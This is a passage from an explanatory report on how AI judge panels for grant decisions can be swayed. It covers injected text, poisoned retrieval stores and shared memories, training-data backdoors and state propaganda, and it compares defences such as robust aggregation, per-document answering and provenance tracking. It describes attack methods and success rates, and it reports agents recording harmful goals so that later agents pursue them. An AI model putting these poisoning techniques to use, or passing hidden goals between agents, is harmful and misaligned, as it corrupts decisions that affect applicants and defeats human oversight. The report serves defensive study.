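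Suppose five judges score a weak application 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 out of ten, and the foundation funds anything with a combined score of at least seven. The table compares the mean, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores, the median (the middle score), and a majority vote in which each judge votes to fund if its own score is at least seven.

| What the attack does | Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Votes to fund |
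|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 |
| One judge gives 10 | 10, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Two judges give 10 | 10, 10, 5, 6, 6 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Three judges give 10 | 10, 10, 10, 6, 6 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10 | 3 |
| Every judge adds 2 | 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 | 3 |

The median and the majority vote withstand two swayed judges. The plain mean and the trimmed mean both fail, the latter because trimming one score from each end protects against only one extreme judge. Every rule fails once the attack sways three judges, and the median then ends up higher than the mean.

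The last row is the most worrying for a jury whose members all read the same text. No judge gives an extreme score, so a robust rule has nothing to discard, and the application is funded under all four rules. Small shifts of this kind are plausible, because attacks moved GPT-5's scores by the equivalent of about one point on average. A shift of that size is enough for an applicant whose honest score is close to the threshold.

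Acharya and colleagues prove that if even one judge has some chance of giving corrupted scores, and those scores can be arbitrarily far off, the error of the mean has no upper limit, however many judges are added. In practice, a scale from 0 to 10 limits the error, as long as the software rejects scores outside it.

They prefer the geometric median, which resists a corrupted minority of judges and is useful when judges score several qualities at once. It treats each judge's scores as a single point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. A judge that gives the lowest mark for merit and the highest for feasibility may not look unusual on either quality alone, but its point lies far from the others.

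The geometric median was compared with the mean on juries of three open models, with some of the judges' scores replaced by corrupted ones. In one test, which used a scale from 0 to 4, 30% of the judgements were replaced with random combinations of the lowest and highest marks. The typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The two rules performed about equally well when every corrupted score was zero, or the reverse of the correct one. Without any corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, so using it as a precaution sacrifices little accuracy.

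But these tests corrupted each judge's score separately. With a 30% chance per judge, at least two of three judges are corrupted in 21.6% of cases. If a single text corrupted all three together, the figure would be 30%, and no way of combining the scores would help. Even without an attack, the correlation between the judges' large errors was 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

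### When judges measure the attacks

Researchers also use AI judges to decide whether an attack worked, so judges' errors affect the evidence about attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used safety judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models to five attack methods. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

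The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do much better on the full set of responses. The result mainly shows that flagged responses are often harmless, and that a second judge doesn't reliably catch the mistake.

Pooling the judges helped little. On several kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

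False alarms make repeated attempts look even more effective, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on repeated sampling, but its rate was the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack works.

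The same errors can make attacks appear to transfer. If a judge tends to misread replies on a certain topic as harmful, it may count two models as broken by the same text when neither was. This is a concern for studies that use an AI judge to score jailbreaks, such as the comparison of 20 open models by Angell and colleagues. It doesn't affect the web-agent tests, where the researchers counted clicks on planted links. Attacks on juries are easier to measure than jailbreaks because the outcome is the jury's own score, which no other judge has to assess.

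## Poisoned documents and memories that every member reads

The grant panel's members read the application and also look things up in the foundation's database, on the web and in notes from earlier cases. If they all use the same sources, an attacker who corrupts one source can mislead the whole panel without putting anything suspicious in the application.

### Why a good reader may believe a forged record

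A reviewing agent can safely ignore any order it finds in an application, because applicants have no authority to give it orders. It can follow that rule without knowing anything about the project. It has no such rule for facts, because its job is to take them from the application and the database, and a false statement can look exactly like a true one.

A filter that catches most planted orders can still miss most planted false facts and polite requests. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent all three kinds of message to AI assistants that handle email and keep long-term notes. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the false facts and polite requests. A detector trained to find injected instructions caught none of the messages.

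Suppose the panel's five members run on unrelated models, never obey instructions in documents, and always draw the conclusion that the evidence best supports. The database contains a forged notice that dismisses the applicant's misconduct finding as a clerical error. If one in a thousand such notices is forged and nothing in the text shows that this one is, each member should be 99.9% confident that it is genuine. All five will then vote on that basis and be wrong, even though they reasoned correctly.

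*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help here. The theorem assumes that jurors' votes are independent given the truth, but in many expert panels, and arguably in every courtroom, the votes also depend on a shared body of evidence. If misleading records decide 2% of the foundation's cases, a panel of perfect reasoners will get those cases wrong whether it has five members or five thousand.

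The thought experiment leaves out that a perfect reasoner, if it knew that applicants sometimes forge notices, would be more suspicious of notices that benefit an applicant. It might ask for confirmation before voting, but it would need another source to check.

### More readers or more sources

Real models sometimes reject a forged record. Suppose each of five different models accepts it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least three accept it is

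10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

Five identical copies that always agree would accept the record with probability 0.9. Replacing them with five different models therefore helps the attacker, for the same reason that a larger panel is easier to capture with a strong text. The table shows how the result varies with the voting rule and how convincing the record is.

| Chance that each member accepts the record | At least three of five accept | All five accept |
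|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 59% |

Variety among the members helps under majority rule only if each member is more likely to reject the record than to accept it. Under a unanimity rule, variety helps however likely each member is to accept the record. But one objection is then enough to block the grant, so a rival who plants a damaging record that each member accepts 90% of the time is almost certain to block it.

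The foundation can gain more by varying the sources. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of poisoning any given source and the members believe whatever they read. With one source, the risk that the panel accepts a false fact is 10%, whichever models it uses. If the panel instead requires two of three separately compromised sources to agree, the risk is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%.

The 2.8% figure assumes that the three sources fail independently, which is easy to get wrong. If all three copied half of their facts from the same upstream record, and that record also had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%. An attacker with one password that opens all three databases would bring the risk back to 10%.

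### How a false text reaches the members

Many agents look things up through retrieval-augmented generation. A program called a retriever compares the agent's question with every document in a store and passes the few closest matches to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The retriever and the store are separate from the model, so five members running on five different models will receive much the same documents if they share both and ask similar questions. Mixing models therefore does little to stop a false text from reaching them all.

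*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced attacks that corrupt such a store. An attack works only if the retriever selects a false text for the targeted question and that text then leads the model to give the attacker's answer. On one set of questions, adding five false texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million genuine ones made the system give the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not see the store or query the retriever or the model. The size of the store offered little protection because the model reads only the few documents that the retriever selects.

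The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long superseded, but newer attacks need fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses a single false document, presented as an update to existing knowledge instead of an instruction. An update can explain away the genuine record it contradicts, as the forged notice of a clerical error does. The results varied between datasets and retrievers, and the paper limits its conclusions to the combinations it tested.

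Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that members who run their own searches on the open web often find the same pages. They used 176 questions on 11 topics to study agents that answer a question by running many searches and writing a report. The agents kept returning to a small number of pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

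The researchers then added as few as 13 words to one page in the agents' search results, without changing the live web. Agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs. If the grant panel's five members searched separately and each had that chance of retrieving it, at least three would do so 63% to 91% of the time.

It is less clear how often the text affected the reports. According to the abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited it. According to the introduction, that range is the share of reports that mentioned what the attacker was promoting, among runs in which the agent had received the altered text. If the introduction is right, 22% to 39% of all reports mentioned it. In a separate test on 460 high-risk questions about dietary supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time. The researchers couldn't test the attack on commercial services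 from OpenAI and Google without changing the live web.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test called SafeSearch, in which Dong and colleagues gave every agent the same unreliable website among real search results. Across 300 test cases, the highest attack success rate for any agent was 90.5%, and false claims that were hard to verify did the most damage. The paper also warns that a website can recognise an AI agent's requests and show the false text only to the agent. A grants officer who followed the panel's citation would see a page without the false text.

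The foundation can check how far a false text spreads by recording what each member retrieves. For shared memory, it could use the measure defined in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which is the fraction of agents, excluding the attacker's own, whose input included at least one poisoned item. If a planted test record reached only the member who checks the applicant's history, it could change at most one vote, unless the members debated.

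### Poisoned fact-checking

A model that reads a false text may still reject it. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested only whether the model accepts the text. Two AI agents argued opposite sides of a factual claim, and the program used the argument for the wrong side as evidence. A third model then read the claim and this evidence and decided whether the claim was true. The claims covered general knowledge, health, climate and science.

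With Qwen3-32B as the fact-checker, the attack produced the wrong verdict in 790 of 800 trials (98.8%). A common detection method blocked none of a further 800 attacks, and 98.3% of those succeeded. In an estimated 23.5% of trials, the model would have given the wrong verdict even without reading the passage. The attack succeeded in 99.0% of the remaining trials, so the model's existing knowledge gave it almost no protection.

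But the fact-checker received no genuine evidence or rebuttal and could not search for any. The researchers argue that a deployed fact-checker can face the same situation. A panel member that read both the original misconduct finding and the forged notice would at least see that they conflict, so 99% is probably too high an estimate for the grant panel.

The study also compared false evidence with injected instructions on four small models. Without defences, the instructions succeeded 45% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. When another language model screened the inputs, the instructions never succeeded, while the attack's passages of false evidence succeeded every time. This fits the results for planted emails, but the screening also stopped nearly all passages from an older attack that used false arguments, so some false evidence is evidently easy to recognise.

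Huang and colleagues report that the attack transferred almost perfectly between small models under most defences. But their program could rewrite a passage after seeing the fact-checker's verdict, so the result seems to show that the program can write a convincing passage for each model, not that one passage convinces them all. They did not combine the fact-checkers into a panel.

### Memories that outlast the case

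An agent with long-term memory writes notes after each task and retrieves the relevant ones later. Suppose the feasibility agent reads an applicant's claim in March that its laboratory has passed a safety inspection, and saves the claim to a memory that the whole panel shares. When the same laboratory applies again in June, all five members rely on the note, which now looks like the panel's own finding.

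In the email tests by Torres and colleagues, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted messages. When the researchers then made an ordinary request to which the false note was relevant, the note changed what the assistant did about 60% of the time on average. The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four base models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one scenario, an email said that a colleague's address had changed, and the assistant later sent the colleague's mail to the attacker. If five different models each independently acted on the same false note 60% of the time, a majority would do so 68% of the time.

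Memory can also blur the difference between facts and instructions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoryDojo* that an agent may save an instruction from a stranger's email as its user's own preference. They planted one hostile instruction in something an agent read during the first task of a series, then counted how often the agent carried it out in later tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and its only information from earlier tasks was what its memory system retrieved.

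A plainly worded instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The table gives the results after a program reworded the instruction to suit each system. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations and the tasks were more varied.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected in the harder test |
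|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 5.3% |

The low figures in the last column are only partly reassuring, because an attacker may need to influence only one decision. With Memora, 45% of the series in the harder test still had at least one affected task.

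The researchers also tested the reworded instructions on three other models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. On all four models, Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks, while A-MEM and Memora had high shares. A panel that mixes models but shares one memory system may therefore keep much of the same weakness.

Deleting the original note may not solve the problem, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may write new notes about what it did. In the tests behind the table's middle columns, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that returned poisoned notes included at least one of these later notes. *MemSecBench* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent can forget a poisoned entry, as well as whether it stores and uses one.

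A poisoned memory can also affect people who never saw the original message. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes workplace assistants that keep one memory for everyone in a chat channel. Any member of the channel, or anyone using a member's stolen account, can shape the answers that others receive later. The paper's attack plants an entry that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears. Its success rate reached 95% in the most favourable tests.

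False precedents can do similar harm. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted invented accounts of past successes in the memory of an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent retrieved them when it faced similar tasks and copied the unsafe methods they described, such as skipping checks. The effect lasted across sessions until someone cleared the memory. The attack relied on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, which a grant reviewer has no reason to do. But a forged record of a grant panel successfully funding similar projects without ethics approval could still mislead the panel.

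A shared memory can also serve models from more than one vendor. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes systems that move stored memories between different vendors' models, and warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain them, because every agent trusts the shared store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents with harmful goals recorded them so that a later agent, sometimes running on a different model, would pursue them. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

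### When members reject the poison or never find it

The strongest results come from tests in which the false text had little competition. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that modern search agents follow up on what they find, which often dilutes the effect of a single false page. The attack became much more successful when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search and make the entries support each other, but most grant applicants would have much less access than that.

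Models also differ in how they respond when a document contradicts what they learned in training. *KEPo* (2026), which attacks systems that organise retrieved facts as a network, found that success varied somewhat between models and attributes the variation to these differences. Wang and Mannby likewise found that the success of forged files depended heavily on which model read them. Prior knowledge might help a panel reject a false claim about well-known science, but it won't help with an obscure applicant's employment history, which none of the models is likely to know.

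How an agent uses its memory can matter as much as what it knows. ExpeL, one of five designs that Torres and colleagues tested, treats old notes as examples of past work instead of established facts. Depending on the model, it acted on false notes 28% to 63% of the time, the lowest rates of the five. But it followed a standard injected instruction 92% of the time, while three of the other designs almost never did. A panel that included ExpeL for its resistance to false facts would gain a member that is vulnerable to injected instructions.

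Different search habits can help a mixed panel even when its members readily accept forgeries. Suppose each member searches separately, finds the forged record half of the time, and then accepts it with probability 0.9. Each member is misled 45% of the time, and if the members are independent, a majority is misled 41% of the time. If every member received the record, a majority would be misled 99.1% of the time at the same acceptance rate. The gain disappears if the members use the same search service and it ranks the forged record first for all of them.

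The foundation can test its own panel by running the same applications twice, with and without a planted false record. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) uses this design for agents that recommend products, keeping the question and the false claim the same while changing the web pages around them. The important results for the grant panel would be how many members retrieve the record, how many of those change their votes, and whether the same members do so each time.

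## Poisoned training data and public information

The models on a panel can share a source of error even if they come from five suppliers and use no common database, because their base models learned from much of the same material. This material includes web pages, other models' outputs and public reference works such as Wikipedia. An attacker who planted a text there could influence all five models before the foundation chose any of them.

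Much of the overlap comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open collections of training text. Commercial developers probably use it too, but outsiders don't know exactly what their training data contains.

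### How many documents a backdoor takes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A grant reviewer with a backdoor could assess ordinary applications fairly but vote to fund any that contained a certain phrase. If models from several suppliers had the same backdoor, an attacker could use that phrase to sway all of them at the first attempt. The foundation's tests would probably miss the backdoor, because the panel members would fail together only on applications that contained the phrase.

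*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), published in October 2025, was then the largest experiment on planting backdoors through web text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the input.

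A hundred planted documents were not enough to poison any model, but 250 were enough at every size. Larger models train on more text, so those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had assumed in earlier studies that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. If a fixed number is enough, one batch of planted documents might affect several developers' models even if their training sets differ greatly in size.

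The main experiment tested only a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. A panel member with that backdoor would disrupt the panel, but it wouldn't cast the vote an attacker wants. Souly and colleagues also made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, but they planted that backdoor during fine-tuning, not in web text. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in web text survives safety training. In a smaller test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text.

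The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which a real attacker usually can't do. Anthropic argues in its summary of the study that getting text into a training set at all is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train models of three sizes, then turned each model into a working agent through three further stages of clean training. They tested two triggers, a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it and ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows the share of test requests for which at least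 one of 32 runs produced the attacker's command.

| Model size (parameters) | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The backdoor clearly survived, but a panel member votes only once, so the success rate of a single run matters more to the foundation. The 92.7% figure is consistent with a single-run rate as low as 2.9%.

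The attack also took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of their training text, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents in a test of the rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter model, down from 20.0%. Those figures come from one training run at each level, but they suggest that the number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

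Graf and colleagues studied a planted preference instead of a backdoor. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to keep the backdoor. Both trends may be real, since the two studies planted different things. Neither study tested a model larger than the 13 billion parameters that Souly and colleagues reached, and neither shows what would happen in a frontier model.

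A planted preference needs no trigger. If it made every panel member slightly more favourable to one laboratory, it could slightly raise every score they give that laboratory, and no voting rule can correct a bias that all members share.

### How planted text could reach several developers

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often comments planted on web pages would end up in a training set. They simulated the process without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections, standard software extracted the comment text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the usual filters. The share of pages on which an attempt would succeed is

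0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated tools.

Differences in how developers filter web pages give only limited protection to a panel of models from different developers. If an attacker repeats one false claim across enough pages, each developer could keep a different few hundred of them and still train its model on the claim.

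Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed odd-looking poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. A plain falsehood may therefore reach several models more easily than a backdoor with a strange trigger.

A backdoor might also spread between models that learn from each other's outputs. Earlier experiments showed that training on a shared teacher's answers can give models common weaknesses. A backdoor might not spread this way, because the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' tests almost never produced the command without the trigger, so a teacher's ordinary answers would contain few examples of it. None of these studies tested whether backdoors spread through a teacher's answers.

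### Evidence from models in use

These experiments show that poisoning is feasible. There seems to be no documented case of an attacker planting text that changed the behaviour of commercial models from several developers.

The closest evidence concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They found that 1.64% of its documents shared long passages with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the text.

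The researchers then gave several widely used commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from these articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so they had probably seen the text in training. To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of it. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, later repeated some of the tests on current models. These models completed the phrases at much higher rates, and all still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

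This is good evidence that one body of text reached several commercial models, but weaker evidence that it changed their answers. Chinese-language writing may be more favourable to China even where the state did not influence it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their results could have another explanation, but argue that state influence best explains the results taken together. They believe the influence on AI has so far been unintentional.

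### Propaganda written for AI systems

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is a more disputed case because its operators may be deliberately writing for AI systems. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the network targets AI systems deliberately. It was written by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic.

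In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that audit for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The paper's own test put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, producing 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

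Almost all of those citations came in answers to questions about details that mainstream sources had not covered. The critics therefore blame "data voids", topics with little reliable information, rather than deliberate manipulation. Chatbots do much better on well-documented events. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

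The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. The critics' explanation is also a concern for the foundation, because few people write about a little-known applicant's laboratory and the applicant could supply most of the online information about it. The critics also found that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions, and a panel is vulnerable to this kind of joint failure.

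NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a failure rate of over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, but that audit covered false claims in the news generally. The two audits used different questions and definitions of failure, so they don't show whether chatbots are improving.

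### Training or live search

These audits provide little evidence about whether chatbots learned the falsehoods in training. All the chatbots in NPR's test could search the web, and the falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late for many of the models to have learned them in training. Gizmodo reported that seven of the ten chatbots in the 2025 audit cited specific Pravda articles, and these citations also suggest live search. Meduza's (2025) headline referred to training data, but the NewsGuard quotation below it referred to chatbots' "retrieved data".

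There is evidence that the network's articles could enter training sets. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab couldn't test whether a model had learned them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of the articles.

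That model could reproduce an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. So a model hasn't necessarily learned a text just because the archive contains it. This weakens the lab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers.

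A chatbot with live search may also find the propaganda through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite the network. If a panel checks a claim against both Wikipedia and a news site, both could be relying on the same article.

The foundation can block a website from its agents' searches, but it can't remove what a model has already learned. To find the source of a false answer, it could ask the same questions with search on and off. A false answer that appears only with search on probably comes from the search results. One that remains with search off could come from training, or the model could have made it up.

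### What a buyer can learn about shared ancestry

The foundation can start by asking each supplier which base model its product uses, because products with different names may be closely related. Lapa, a regional model, is built on Google's Gemma. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) suggests that when Lapa answers in Russian, it may fall back on what Gemma originally learned.

For models with published training data, the foundation can check which collections they share and how the developers filtered the data. Two models that started from the same archive can end up with different training data if their developers filtered it differently. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of one open model removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, which, as far as they know, nobody had done before.

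The foundation can test closed models for shared text by asking each one to complete distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did. It would need many phrases. If a model completes only 3% of the phrases from material it has seen, a test with 100 phrases would still find nothing about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), assuming that the results are independent. Two models that complete the same obscure phrases probably learned from some of the same text, but models that don't may also share text, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

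No such test can show that two closed models have nothing in common. The foundation would have to rely on the suppliers to disclose whether they trained on another model's outputs, and even a supplier may not know what a web archive contained. Phrase tests also can't rule out a shared backdoor, since the tester would have to guess the trigger. Ordinary performance tests don't help either, because the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment did about as well on them as the clean ones.

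## Separating sources, inputs and authority

The foundation can't verify that five closed models have different weaknesses, but it can decide what each member reads, who can send it messages and what it may do. These arrangements can protect even a panel whose members all run on one base model. The table shows which premise each kind of separation can make false.

| What the foundation separates | Example | Premise that this can make false |
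|---|---|---|
| Sources | Two members use the foundation's database, and three use the records of universities and publishers | The hostile text reaches enough members |
| Views of the input | Only two members read the project description | The hostile text reaches enough members |
| Channels between members | Members vote without reading each other's opinions | What sways one member sways the others |
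| Powers to act | Members recommend, and a program with fixed rules releases the money | The combining rule turns the failures into the decision the attacker wants |
| A check that doesn't read the hostile text | A grants officer telephones the university | Nothing outside the panel catches the text |

### Answering from each document alone

Suppose a panel member retrieves ten documents about an applicant. The software normally joins them into one text, so a hostile document can change how the model reads the other nine. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the model answer from each document separately and then combined the answers. A hostile document can then corrupt only one of the ten answers, however persuasive the document is.

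For multiple-choice questions, the RobustRAG method takes a majority vote. For longer answers, one version counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

RobustRAG can guarantee correct answers to some individual questions, whatever a hostile document contains and however much the attacker knows about the system. With one hostile document among ten, the guarantee covered 69% of multiple-choice questions for Llama 2 7B. For questions that needed a short written answer, it covered 26% to 38%, depending on the model, the dataset and the way of combining answers. In tests with actual attacks on question answering, RobustRAG cut their success rates from as high as 97% to 15% or less.

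The method reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Llama 2 answered 78% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with it and 79% without it. The largest loss on written answers was seven percentage points. Having the model read documents in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. Losses were larger for longer texts. Quality scores for biographies written by Mistral 7B fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the foundation would have to measure both the guarantee and the losses again.

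The guarantee holds only when useful genuine documents outnumber hostile ones. It disappeared when five of the ten documents were hostile, and the PoisonedRAG attack planted five false texts per question. A grant panel may be even more vulnerable, because a misconduct finding may appear in a single record, and one forged notice is enough to equal that number. Reading the record and the notice separately also hides the contradiction between them, unless the software compares the answers and reports it.

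The foundation could use the same idea across its panel by giving each document to only one member. Two hostile documents could then sway at most two members, even if all five ran on the same model and it failed to detect any forgery. But each member would see only a fifth of the evidence, and any member that reads the whole application would still be exposed to hostile text in it.

### Filtering out the odd document

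*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious documents before the model answers. A separate open model reads the question with each document in turn. Software records how each document shifts that model's internal representation, then drops the documents whose shifts differ most from the majority's.

The paper proves that the filter leaves only genuine documents under two main conditions. Hostile documents must be a minority of those retrieved, and each must shift the representation in a clearly different direction from the genuine ones. The paper doesn't claim that every false document meets the second condition. In its experiments, the filter kept attack success low even when attackers knew the method, but those attackers could not query the separate model that did the filtering.

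This kind of filter can also remove accurate information. If nine documents praise an applicant and one correctly reports misconduct, the filter may remove that one as an outlier. The foundation should therefore have someone look at what the filter removes from a disputed case.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a related approach for agents' memories in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*. Their method adds slight noise to the numbers that represent each stored note, looks for notes that respond abnormally, and gradually reduces their influence on later searches. They report that it cut the success of backdoor attacks on memory by over 95%. The method assumes that only a small fraction of the notes are malicious and that these are unusually sensitive to the noise. A false note in ordinary words, such as a claim that a laboratory passed an inspection, may not be. Two of the three measures that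 the method adds together are also calculated from the same quantity, so the three provide less independent evidence than separate measures would.

### Tracing where claims come from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, including who entered it and when. A panel with reliable provenance could ignore any claim about an applicant's record that the applicant could have written. It would then ignore a forged notice, however convincing, because the rule doesn't depend on the notice's wording.

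*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that provenance is among the few signals an attacker can't easily manipulate, but Xiang and colleagues treat timestamps and search rankings as unreliable because attackers can fake them. The two views are compatible if the foundation's own system labels a document's provenance when it arrives. A log entry showing that the applicant's account uploaded a letter is useful evidence, unlike a date typed into the letter.

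The weak point is whoever or whatever assigns the labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the labeler as under-specified in every system it surveyed. One of those systems trusts a document if someone forgot to set its label. A trusted employee can also be tricked into pasting in a stranger's text, which the system then labels as the employee's own.

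Provenance also helps the foundation count origins instead of documents, since three web pages that copy one press release are a single source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and over time. A similar check might show that an applicant's publication count doubled in one database a week before the deadline and stayed the same everywhere else. After a capture, provenance would help the foundation find other decisions that relied on the same entry.

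Under this rule, the panel also discounts genuine evidence that has no independent source. This would hurt a young researcher whose achievements appear only in the application more than a famous one.

### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

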